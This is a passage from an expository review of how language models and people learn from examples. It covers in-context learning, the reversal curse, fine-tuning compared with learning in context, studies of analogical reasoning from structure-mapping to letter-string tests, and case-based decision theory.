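The first example fits every rule, so it changes nothing. The second eliminates one rule, and only the third distinguishes the user's rule from the favourite. After two examples, the model would probably have given a wrong answer that fitted everything in the prompt, just as the volume rule fitted every book parcel.

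The general calculation is

p(answer | examples) = Σ p(answer | rule, examples) × p(rule | examples), summed over the rules,

where p(rule | examples) is proportional to p(rule) × p(examples | rule). The starting weights, p(rule), come from training, and the prompt supplies the examples. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, explain why training should lead here. If every training sequence comes from a freshly drawn rule, no other way of predicting has a lower expected error. A real network only approximates the sum.

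To test the idea, they trained a small model with 300 million weights on no real language. Each training sequence was a stream of bytes from a different randomly wired program. They then fixed the weights and fed the model Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Its prediction loss began at eight bits per byte, equivalent to guessing at random among the 256 possible bytes. After a million bytes, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

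With the same weights and 8,192 examples in the context, the model also picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was twice the other, and 68% of the time when they were close. It made no progress on the digits of π, which follow a definite rule but look random.

This is good evidence that practice on many tasks can produce in-context learning, even for material quite unlike the practice tasks. It is weaker evidence about language, since predicting the next byte doesn't require knowing what a sentence means. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also chose the settings of their random programs partly by how well the resulting models predicted real text, so the settings carried a little information about language.

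### The reversal curse

Models can often do much more with a fact in the context than with the same fact in the weights. The best-known demonstration is *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It fine-tuned GPT-3, which means training the finished model further, on a small set of facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could supply the name for a given description 96.7% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, it almost never could, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

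GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Training not to reveal personal information might explain part of the gap, though models without such training also did much better in one direction. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

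Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names in their normal order. This helped a good deal with reversals, but it supplies the missing direction rather than getting the model to infer it.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the context

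*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) systematically compares two ways of giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new information, fine-tuning the model on it and placing the training set in the context. Most of the material used nonsense words so that the model could not already know the answers.

| Material | Amount | What the test required | Result |
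|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | 3,600 examples | Name the person from the description | Nearly perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 100 facts, 10 examples of each | Reverse the comparison | Context better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples | Draw the conclusion from two statements | Context much better; fine-tuning somewhat above chance |
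| A made-up hierarchy of animals and objects | 110 categories, 2,200 documents | Reverse facts, combine them, or reason from a single fact | Context moderately better overall, with little advantage on single facts |

The celebrity test had four names to choose from, so a score near zero is worse than random guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the description.

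Fine-tuning did, however, produce some correct reversals in the hierarchy, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. On some of the tests, a smaller model, Flash-8B, did worse in context than after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also improved greatly, and in many cases beat in-context learning, when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model draw inferences from the material in context and then added those inferences to the training set. Evidently a model can store these conclusions in its weights, but doesn't learn them from ordinary training on the facts.

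Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Latent learning* that models miss some uses of past experience because training changes their weights to help with the current task. For example, predicting "Plato taught Aristotle" rewards a model for recalling Aristotle from Plato, but not Plato from Aristotle. Rats do better. In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes and ignored the food and water, but went straight to them when they later had a reason to. When the researchers gave their models a retrieval system that always put a relevant past experience back into the context, the models handled many of the uses they had previously missed.

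Research in 2026 has narrowed, but not closed, the gap between how well models reason from facts learned in training and from facts in their context. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. As it reasons, the model writes out the facts it remembers, which puts them in its context, where it can combine them. On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model given all the documents in its context. It also reasoned this way about a second set of facts, for which it had received no such reasoning training.

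Pure reversals remained hard. When asked to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model listed fictional celebrities one by one, recalling each description until one matched. This works only if the right name comes up and the model recalls its description correctly. Scores stayed well below those for in-context learning.

Another approach is to hide words during training and have the model fill them in using the words before and after them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this raised accuracy on reversed celebrity facts from near zero to 45% for Google's Gemma 3 and 86% for BERT, an older type of model. Accuracy fell back to zero if the training never hid the name the test asked for. Inside the networks, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than facts that merely shared a subject or, in Gemma's case, had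 nothing in common. The training seems to have made the models store each fact and its reverse separately, although the tests could have missed a more complicated link between them.

Fine-tuning does better on a different sort of task. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 openly available models artificial languages made of digits and other symbols, using up to 1,024 example strings. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better than in-context learning when the test strings came from the same language as the examples. When they came from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if that language was close to the original.

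These results are compatible, because every training string follows the grammar, whereas the reverse of a fact may not appear in the training data at all. Training a model's weights works well for learning what many examples have in common, but much less well for making a single fact usable for a new purpose. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), models could recite newly trained facts almost perfectly after a few passes through the data, but their accuracy at chaining facts together never exceeded 61%. Larger models had the same problem.

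The advantage of fine-tuning over in-context learning also depends on the amount of material. According to the theory in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), if everything relevant fits in the context and the model retains it, fine-tuning can do better only to the extent that the model fails to use that information in context. Fine-tuning can have a larger advantage when the material exceeds the context window. All of these experiments used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the gap may now be smaller.

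### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests how well current models generalise across small changes to a question. It has 544 easy questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout but require the same skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

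Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would be right on a single try, and the chance that it would get a whole family right four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right |
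|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models do better because their errors cluster on particular questions.

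Among the 12 best models, in between 61% and 85% of the families with any error, the model made errors on just one of the four variants and got the other three right every time. A model that lacked the skill altogether would tend to fail the whole family, so these models had the skill and could usually apply it, but some small change made them fail on one variant. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, so something about that question must be hard for them.

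Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. A model that counts five mugs when there are six can apply the right rule and still give the wrong answer. Extra reasoning does little to prevent these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

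About 8% of wrong answers look more like the mistake of applying the volume rule to the pillows. In these, the model gave the textbook solution to a famous riddle even though a crucial detail had been changed, or it accepted a false premise.

The exam overstates how often models fail at everyday questions, because it includes only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable, because they were not tested on the variants or on repeated questions. Working with pen and paper, people got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, a lower score than each of the top five models. People did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning, roughly the reverse of the models.

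### How much experience people and models need

Children hear perhaps 30 to 40 million words by age three, at the upper end, and about 100 million by adolescence. Leading language models train on trillions. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) puts the difference at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich put it at a factor of a million. The estimates vary with the person's age and the choice of model.

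*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that children learn differently from language models. It uses parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In the best-fitting model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to the power κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. For example, a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo, even though the same child, as a toddler, may have heard "book" thousands of times before saying it.

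Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' κ stayed around 1. Children's learning may speed up because their brains mature, or because the language they already know helps them interpret new words. The data cannot separate these explanations. Parents' reports also partly reflect how talkative a child is. GPT-2 is a poor guide to how a current model handles a new word in its context, although Frank notes that in-context learning usually emerges only after far more data than any child receives.

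Language models seem to need much less text to learn grammar than the size of modern training sets suggests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) compared models trained on child-sized amounts of text. On a standard test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, much of the learning happened within the first 10 million words. Some constructions didn't follow this pattern, such as questions, which models formed about as badly after 50 million words as after 10 million. *Baby Scale* (2026), which used recordings from individual children's homes, found that grammar improved with more data even at this scale, while word meaning and knowledge of the world improved much less.

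That last result would be expected if children get meaning and world knowledge largely from outside language. A child who learns the word "cup" has usually been seeing, holding and dropping cups for months. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* proposes that the child then only has to link the word to a concept they have already built through their senses. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats all comparisons between children's words and models' tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as rough illustrations, since people's experience is also physical and interactive.

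Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich go further and count evolution as experience. They argue that a child is born with expectations about what a language can be, while a model has to extract the equivalent from its training text. Their own model is meant to have such expectations before it sees any text, and it learned to predict English from about a million bytes, far less than a child hears. But it had first trained on 150 billion tokens from random programs. They call the result of that training prior knowledge, yet the total experience was still enormous. Nobody knows how to express evolution's contribution to a child in the same units.

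A large model also learns dozens of languages, along with law, medicine and programming, from its trillions of words of training data, and no person learns all of that in a lifetime. The gap in data between models and people would be smaller if it were adjusted for the breadth of what each learns, but nobody has a good way to make that adjustment.

Someone deciding whether to use a model for new work may find it more useful to ignore the prior experience of both models and people, and compare how much each needs to learn the next task. Models can need very little in context, as with the three examples of dax. However, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that models still learn an entirely new field less efficiently than people do, considering how many related tasks the models have already practised. It adds that no general method exists for carrying what a model learns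 in one context beyond it.

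## Analogical reasoning

People can sometimes solve a new problem using a single earlier case from a very different field. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) lists several scientific theories based on analogies, including the hydraulic model of blood circulation, which treats the heart as a pump. One case can be enough because its relations, such as what causes what, carry over to the new problem.

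### The steps of an analogy

Suppose a medical student wants to work out the effects of a patient's leaking heart valve. The student once repaired a garden pump with a leaking valve. The table lists what the student knows about the heart and the pump, with each relation first and the things it relates in brackets.

| Pump | Heart |
|---|---|
| pushes(pump, water) | pushes(heart, blood) |
| flows(water, pipe) | flows(blood, artery) |
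| causes(pushing, flow) | causes(pushing, flow) |
| leaks(pump valve) | leaks(heart valve) |
| causes(leak, backflow of water) | not yet known |
| causes(backflow, extra work for the pump) | not yet known |
| metal(pump) | muscular(heart) |
| beside(pump, shed) | nothing similar |

The analogy then takes five steps:

1. Retrieval: the leaking heart valve reminds the student of the pump.
2. Mapping: the student matches the pump with the heart, the water with the blood, the pipe with the artery and one valve with the other.
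3. Inference: the student fills in the two unknown entries. Some blood will flow backwards, and the heart will have to work harder to deliver the same amount.
4. Checking: both conclusions are true of hearts, but others need changing. The student switched the pump off to replace its valve. Stopping a patient's heart would be fatal unless something else pumped the blood, so in open-heart surgery a machine takes over.
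5. Storage: the student remembers the general pattern, that a leak in a one-way valve wastes some of the work of whatever is pushing.

Novick and Holyoak (1991) noted that research had concentrated on retrieval, mapping and learning. They studied another step, adapting an old solution to a new problem. Retrieval is hard for a different reason from the other steps because, as *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) points out, the useful case could be anywhere in memory and may have little obvious similarity to the new one.

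### Which relations to carry over

A pump and a heart each have many features, most of them irrelevant to an analogy between the two. The leading account of how people choose among these features is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She argues that the rules for making an analogy depend only on the form of the descriptions, not on their subject. People match relations between objects and largely ignore the features of single objects, such as being made of metal.

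They also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. A heart and a clock both beat regularly, but that similarity doesn't suggest anything else about the heart. The heart and the pump share a chain of causes, so a fact about one part of the pump suggests a fact about the corresponding part of the heart. Systematicity also explains why the student doesn't conclude that the heart is beside a shed, since the shed has no connection to the leak.

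The theory separates analogy from other kinds of similarity. A human heart and a pig's heart share both relations and object features, so they are literally similar. A heart and a red rubber ball share only some features of appearance.

Forbus and Hinrichs report, in *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, that people take less time to name a difference between two things when the things are very similar. This fits the view that people compare things by first lining them up. A car and a van line up easily, for example, which makes the van's larger load space stand out. If people simply listed features, they should find it easier to name a difference between very different things, which have more differences to choose from.

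### Programs that match, retrieve and generalise

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) turns Gentner's theory into a program. Given descriptions like those in the table, it works roughly as follows:

1. It pairs statements that use the same relation. Pairing pushes(pump, water) with pushes(heart, blood) also pairs the pump with the heart and the water with the blood.
2. It rules out conflicts. If the heart's description also includes flows(blood, vein), the pipe could match the artery or the vein, but not both in one mapping.
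3. It scores the pairings. A matched cause raises the score of the statements it connects, so the artery beats the vein if only the flow in the artery has a stated cause.
4. It merges compatible pairings, best first, into at most three overall mappings.
5. It copies over statements that are missing from the heart's description but connected to the matched ones, with "heart" in place of "pump" and so on.

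SME calls the copied statements candidate inferences, because nothing in the matching guarantees that they are true.

Running SME on every case in a large memory would take too long, so a second program, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), searches in two stages. The first stage ignores structure. It reduces each description to a list of numbers, such as how often each term appears, and multiplies the lists together to estimate how well two cases would match. The best case goes to the second stage, along with up to two more if their scores are close, and SME runs its full comparison on them.

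Suppose the new case contains the terms "patient", "breathless", "tired", "pushes" and "leaks". The garden pump shares two of them, and an earlier patient with asthma shares three. If these are the only two cases in memory, both can reach SME, which will rank the pump higher. But if the student remembers dozens of tired, breathless patients, those patients fill all three places and the pump never reaches SME. The program can thus fail to retrieve a case that it could easily have mapped.

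A third program, SAGE, keeps a pool of examples and generalisations for each concept, and uses MAC/FAC to find the closest one to each new example. If the two are similar enough, SAGE merges them, replaces the particular objects with placeholders, and records how often each statement has held. After SAGE merged the pump and the heart, "leaks" would have a probability of 1 and "metal" a probability of 0.5. Adding a leaky metal bicycle pump would raise "metal" to 0.67. As examples accumulate, the relations they share keep high probabilities, while the probabilities of incidental details fall.

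Analogical learning needs few examples. *Analogy as the Swiss Army Knife of Human-like Learning* (Forbus, 2024) describes tests on a set of drawings with nine examples of each concept. The best deep-learning system did barely better than chance, and the analogical system SAGE easily beat it. A version of SAGE that also compared the parts of each drawing did better still. On a second, standard set of sketches, that version only equalled ordinary deep-learning systems that had no pretraining. Neither comparison shows how it would do against a current model already trained on billions of images.

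The main weakness of these programs is that they need suitable descriptions. If one description uses "pushes" and the other "expels", SME needs further knowledge to match them. Other software can supply some of what they need. Companion, a Northwestern University system that includes all three programs, learned from instructional analogies in simplified English and sketches, and answered 11 of 14 questions from a New York school examination. But Companion relies on a large hand-built store of knowledge, so it shares some of the General Problem Solver's dependence on people.

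### Copycat

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell objected that choosing the description is a large part of making an analogy. Their program Copycat, developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, builds its own descriptions, but only of short strings of letters. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the task is to change ijk in the same way. Most people answer ijl, because they describe the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet".

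Copycat runs many small procedures in a partly random order. Some detect that two letters are the same or adjacent in the alphabet, some group letters together, and others propose matches between strings. A network of concepts such as "successor", "first" and "opposite" influences which procedures run next, and their results change which concepts are active. A number called the temperature controls the randomness. It is high while the program has found little structure and falls as a coherent description forms.

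The puzzle becomes harder if the second string is xyz, because z has no next letter and Copycat's alphabet doesn't loop back to a. The program may give a literal answer such as xyd. It can also detect that abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet while xyz finishes at the end, and reverse its description of the change. "Last letter" then becomes "first letter", "next" becomes "previous", and the answer is wyz.

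Neither SME nor Copycat is a general solution to analogical reasoning. SME can compare descriptions of any subject, but it needs those descriptions as input. Copycat builds and revises its own descriptions but works only with letters. Researchers still use letter-string analogies as a test because solving them requires almost no knowledge of the world.

### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments on human analogy use a medical puzzle. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

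Gick and Holyoak first gave some people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but mines on them will explode if a large force passes. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The story closely matches the medical problem, with the fortress as the tumour and the army as the rays.

| What people received | Number of people | Gave the solution |
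|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story to consult, and a hint that it might help | 47 | 76% |
| Fortress story memorised with two unrelated ones, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The same three stories, and a hint that one might help | 12 | 92% |

The last two groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling an average of about 33 of its 43 points. The hint did not explain the analogy or even identify the right story, so most people in the group without a hint could probably have done the mapping but didn't think to try. These groups were small, and some answers in the table were incomplete versions of the solution, but later work found the same pattern. Pedone et al. (2001) put the usual solution rates at about 10% with no story and 30% with a story, with roughly another 50% solving the problem after a hint.

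Mapping can also fail. Gick and Holyoak gave another group a story in which the general splits up the army to put on an impressive parade. The solution was the same, but the general's problem was less like the medical one, and the success rate fell from 76% to 49%.

Analogies also had drawbacks. Without a story, 28% of people suggested other approaches, such as shielding the healthy tissue, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress. In a further experiment, people had to solve the general's problem themselves. Those who proposed sending small groups down one road in succession were more likely than the others to propose spreading the ray treatment over time (42% against 14%). That cannot work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally, so the checking step is needed even when two cases match well.

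Comparing examples makes later retrieval easier. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, explains that comparison makes the shared structure more noticeable, and people may then keep it as an abstract pattern, especially if it has a name. Needham and Begg (1991) describe an experiment in which people who read two analogous stories transferred the solution to a medical problem without a hint. But another team found no such transfer when a different experimenter presented the problem in a different typeface and ink, so people may recall even a general pattern only in a familiar setting.

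### Altered alphabets

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings, and compared it with 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of letter-string problem. Webb and his colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without training aimed at it.

One objection was that the model had seen the alphabet many times, and perhaps similar puzzles too. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), found that GPT-3 did worse with a scrambled alphabet and larger steps between letters. For example, if the scrambled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j, and x y l k changes to x y l w, then the same change turns b f z t into b f z n, because n follows t in this alphabet. Someone following the usual alphabet out of habit would answer b f z u.

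Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the most thorough version of this test. They gave 263 people and three GPT models puzzles that used alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved, or symbols in place of letters. On simple puzzles, people did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply. On complicated puzzles, both people and models did badly whether or not the alphabet was changed.

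They found similar weaknesses on two other tasks. In grids of digits with one entry missing, the models, unlike people, did much worse when the gap was not in its usual place at the bottom right. When the models had to choose which of two stories matched a third, the order of the choices affected their answers.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to the early criticism by arguing that the models had difficulty with counting. Using a scrambled alphabet requires finding each letter's position in a list, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used only to look up positions, it did about as well as people. About 46% of its mistakes followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

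The reply is convincing for letter strings, but incomplete. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, so the errors were not simply due to confusion about letter order. But solving a puzzle requires tracking several positions at once, which is harder. Difficulty with counting does not explain the results with the moved gap or the reordered stories, which suggest that the models of that period depended on familiar formats.

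*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) repeated the scrambled-alphabet test on five recent models, with 600 puzzles at each step size.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
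| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In Webb and colleagues' earlier experiment, people scored 51.5% on the two-letter steps. They were online volunteers paid $3 to spend at most ten minutes on six puzzles, so a more motivated group might do better. Even so, puzzles with altered alphabets no longer reveal a general weakness in the best models, and GPT-5.4 is several versions behind OpenAI's latest.

The weaker models had particular trouble with puzzles that required finding and correcting a wrong letter. With two-letter steps, Qwen got 3% of these right and GLM 7%. Long and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 89% on one-letter steps at low reasoning effort and 99% at high effort. This fits the idea that much of the difficulty lies in working through the positions. However, the test uses only one scrambled alphabet, and newer models may have trained on Hodel and West's puzzles, which have been online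 for years. Testing with a new scrambled alphabet would give stronger evidence.

### Relations inside a network

Scores cannot show how a model reaches its answers, so some researchers study its internal workings. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested the open model Llama3-70B on patterns of arbitrary words. For example, given "cup lamp cup", "river shoe river" and "coin tree", the model should answer "coin". The words are unrelated, so knowledge about cups or rivers does not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

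Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark the third one by its role, here "same as the first".
2. Heads in the middle layers work out from the examples which role comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, and produce "coin".

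To test this account, they copied the output of particular heads from one prompt into another, and the model's answer shifted as predicted. When they switched off the heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all of them were off. The heads' output still carried some trace of the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

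This is strong evidence that a language model can represent a relation separately from the things it relates, which is the basis of structure mapping. But the relation was only sameness. The pump analogy requires a connected system of causes, and nobody has traced anything that complicated in the same detail.

Varied training data seems to produce this mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on similar patterns. They then swapped the internal mark for one role with the mark for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. The answer almost never changed to match after training on 200 examples, and always did after 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it did so 5% of the time with two rules in training and 95% of the time with ten. Networks without attention heads also developed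 the mechanism, so network design mattered less than the data.

Li and Webb also trained some networks on data in which each word always had the same role. These networks did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. When the researchers reversed the roles, networks with a larger vocabulary passed, but those with a small vocabulary failed because they had learned which words go where instead of the rule.

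In a different experiment, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small models on two sets of invented objects with the same web of relations. The models learned most of the pairings between the sets and had to work out the rest. They first memorised the facts, then learned to chain facts together, and only later managed the analogies. By then, objects with the same role had matching positions in the two sets' internal representations, and the model could get from one set to the other by adding a fixed list of numbers:

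representation of the counterpart ≈ representation of the object + f.

If a model stored the earlier example this way, adding the same f to "pump", "water" and "pipe" would give something close to "heart", "blood" and "artery". Minegishi and colleagues found similar signs in ordinary language models. Their small models did not learn the analogies when there were too few kinds of relation or when training left out most of the pairings. Making the models larger did not reliably help.

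Some relations may be harder for models to represent than others. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that Llama 3.1 had much the same internal pattern for "antonym" whether the question was asked in English, in French or as multiple choice. They found no stable pattern for "previous" or "next", relations that letter-string puzzles constantly require. This could be another reason, besides trouble with counting, that older models failed on altered alphabets.

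### Separating mapping from recall

A model that solves the radiation problem may have memorised the answer, since the problem has appeared in textbooks for decades. Familiar word analogies have a similar flaw. Models solve these easily, probably because of how they represent single words, so Lewis and Mitchell left them out. Arbitrary words and reversed roles test mapping much better, because memorised associations either don't help or lead to the wrong answer.

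Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, offer the most careful method for testing analogies about real things. One of their items is "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", with the answer George Orwell. They removed an item if the model did not know who wrote the books, since a mistake would then not be evidence about its analogical reasoning. They also removed it if the model gave the right answer without seeing Jane Austen's name, since the model might then be answering from "*1984*" alone.

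Among the remaining items, the models represented the individual books and people about equally well whether they succeeded or failed, but the relation "author of" was often missing when they failed. Replacing the first pair with one from an item the model had solved corrected at most 38.4% of failures. Lee and colleagues corrected up to 38.1% of the other failures by copying information between positions inside the model. So the models sometimes had the relation but did not apply it to the new case, which people usually find easy. The models had only 7 to 14 billion weights and date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may not have the same problem.

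Tests that use stories need a different safeguard, because a model can choose the story that shares the most words with the original. Lee and colleagues offered a true analogy alongside a story that only shared nouns with the original. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the choices, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that on a similar benchmark, Analogical Reasoning over Narratives, models did well when surface and structure agreed but struggled when the analogy was hidden.

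Models do not always favour surface similarity, though. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), people and models invented products by borrowing from an unrelated thing, such as a cactus or a pickle. People mostly borrowed its appearance, while models mostly borrowed how it worked. One researcher rated all 1,400 ideas, so the result needs repeating with independent raters.

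All these tests give the model both halves of the analogy, like the radiation problem with a hint. They therefore provide little evidence about retrieval, the step at which most people failed. Some models solve problems better when the prompt first asks them to recall a related example, as *When Models Know More Than They Say* also reports. But that instruction, like Gick and Holyoak's hint, tells the solver to look for an analogy. A test closer to the condition without a hint would place one useful case among many irrelevant ones, in the context or in saved notes, and then set the new problem without mentioning any of them.

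## Context-specific decision making

Context-specific decision making has no single technical definition, but it can be taken to mean choosing an action based on the features of the present situation. This includes judging which past lessons apply. An analogy can supply one such lesson, but a decision maker often has several, and they may conflict. For example, a doctor who has seen a drug cure one patient and harm another must judge which of them the next patient more closely resembles.

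### Weighing past cases by similarity

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put this kind of judgement into a formula. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, propose that people faced with uncertainty rely at least partly on remembered cases. Each case consists of a problem, the action someone chose and the result. The value of action a in a new problem p is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r), summed over the remembered cases in which the person chose a.

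Here q is the past problem, s(p, q) is its similarity to the present problem p, r is the result, and u(r) is how good that result was. The person picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose someone remembers three cases, two involving action A and one involving action B.

| Action | Past result | Similarity to the present case | Result × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
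| A | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

A has the higher plain average, 5 to 4, but B has the higher weighted sum, 3.2 to 0.6, because A's big success was in a situation quite unlike the present one and its failure was in a very similar one.

The choice also depends on where zero sits on the scale of results. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this point the aspiration level, a result that leaves the person neither pleased nor disappointed. An untried action scores zero, so in this example the person picks B and never tries anything new. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) point out in *Case-Based Optimization* that someone whose aspirations are already met will not even experiment with other actions. If the person instead hoped for a result of 5, each past result would count for 5 less. A would score −4.9 and B −0.8, and any untried action would beat both.

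Scoring every untried action at zero is crude, since people judge new things by similar things they have tried. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) gives the example of a buyer who once owned a house in the same neighbourhood as one now for sale. The paper therefore extends the formula to measure the similarity between pairs of problem and action. For instance, driving on the left in New York resembles driving on the right in London, although the actions are opposites, because both go against traffic.

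### Where the similarity numbers come from

The choice between A and B depends heavily on the similarity numbers. If the case in which A gave 12 had a similarity above about 0.42, the choice would be A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the similarity numbers from a person's choices. The person keeps the same past cases in mind but imagines different results for them. Suppose the person is indifferent between A and B when A gave 12 in its first case and 0 in its second, and B gave 3. The first case must then count a quarter as much as B's case, as it does with similarities of 0.2 and 0.8, because 12 × 0.2 equals 3 × 0.8. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that if the person's choices across such imagined histories satisfy certain consistency conditions, some set of similarity numbers reproduces all the choices. One condition, which they concede is sometimes unreasonable, is that if two histories each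 favour A over B, adding their results together must also favour A.

The method describes how a person judges similarity, and that judgment may be poor. A doctor who consistently treated patients as alike because they shared a surname could satisfy every condition. Good similarity numbers have to reflect the features that affect the outcome, which are often the kind of relations that structure mapping identifies.

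Standards of similarity may also have to change with experience. A doctor with ten past patients must draw on all of them, while one with ten thousand can consider only those of the same age with the same illness. *Perception of probabilities in situations of risk* (2010) applies the theory to how people judge stated probabilities. People who become stricter about similarity as their memory grows learn the true values, but people who don't become stricter remain biased however many cases they collect.

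A language model's weights determine how much each past case in the context affects its output. The model has no table of similarity scores to inspect, so researchers mostly have to infer these effects from its choices.

### The contextual bandit

Machine learning researchers study such choices using a standard problem called the contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round, the learner sees some information about the situation (the context), picks one of several actions, and finds out the reward for that action but not for the others. For a language model, the context in this sense is only part of the text it reads.

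Regret measures how much reward the learner has lost by not always choosing the best action:

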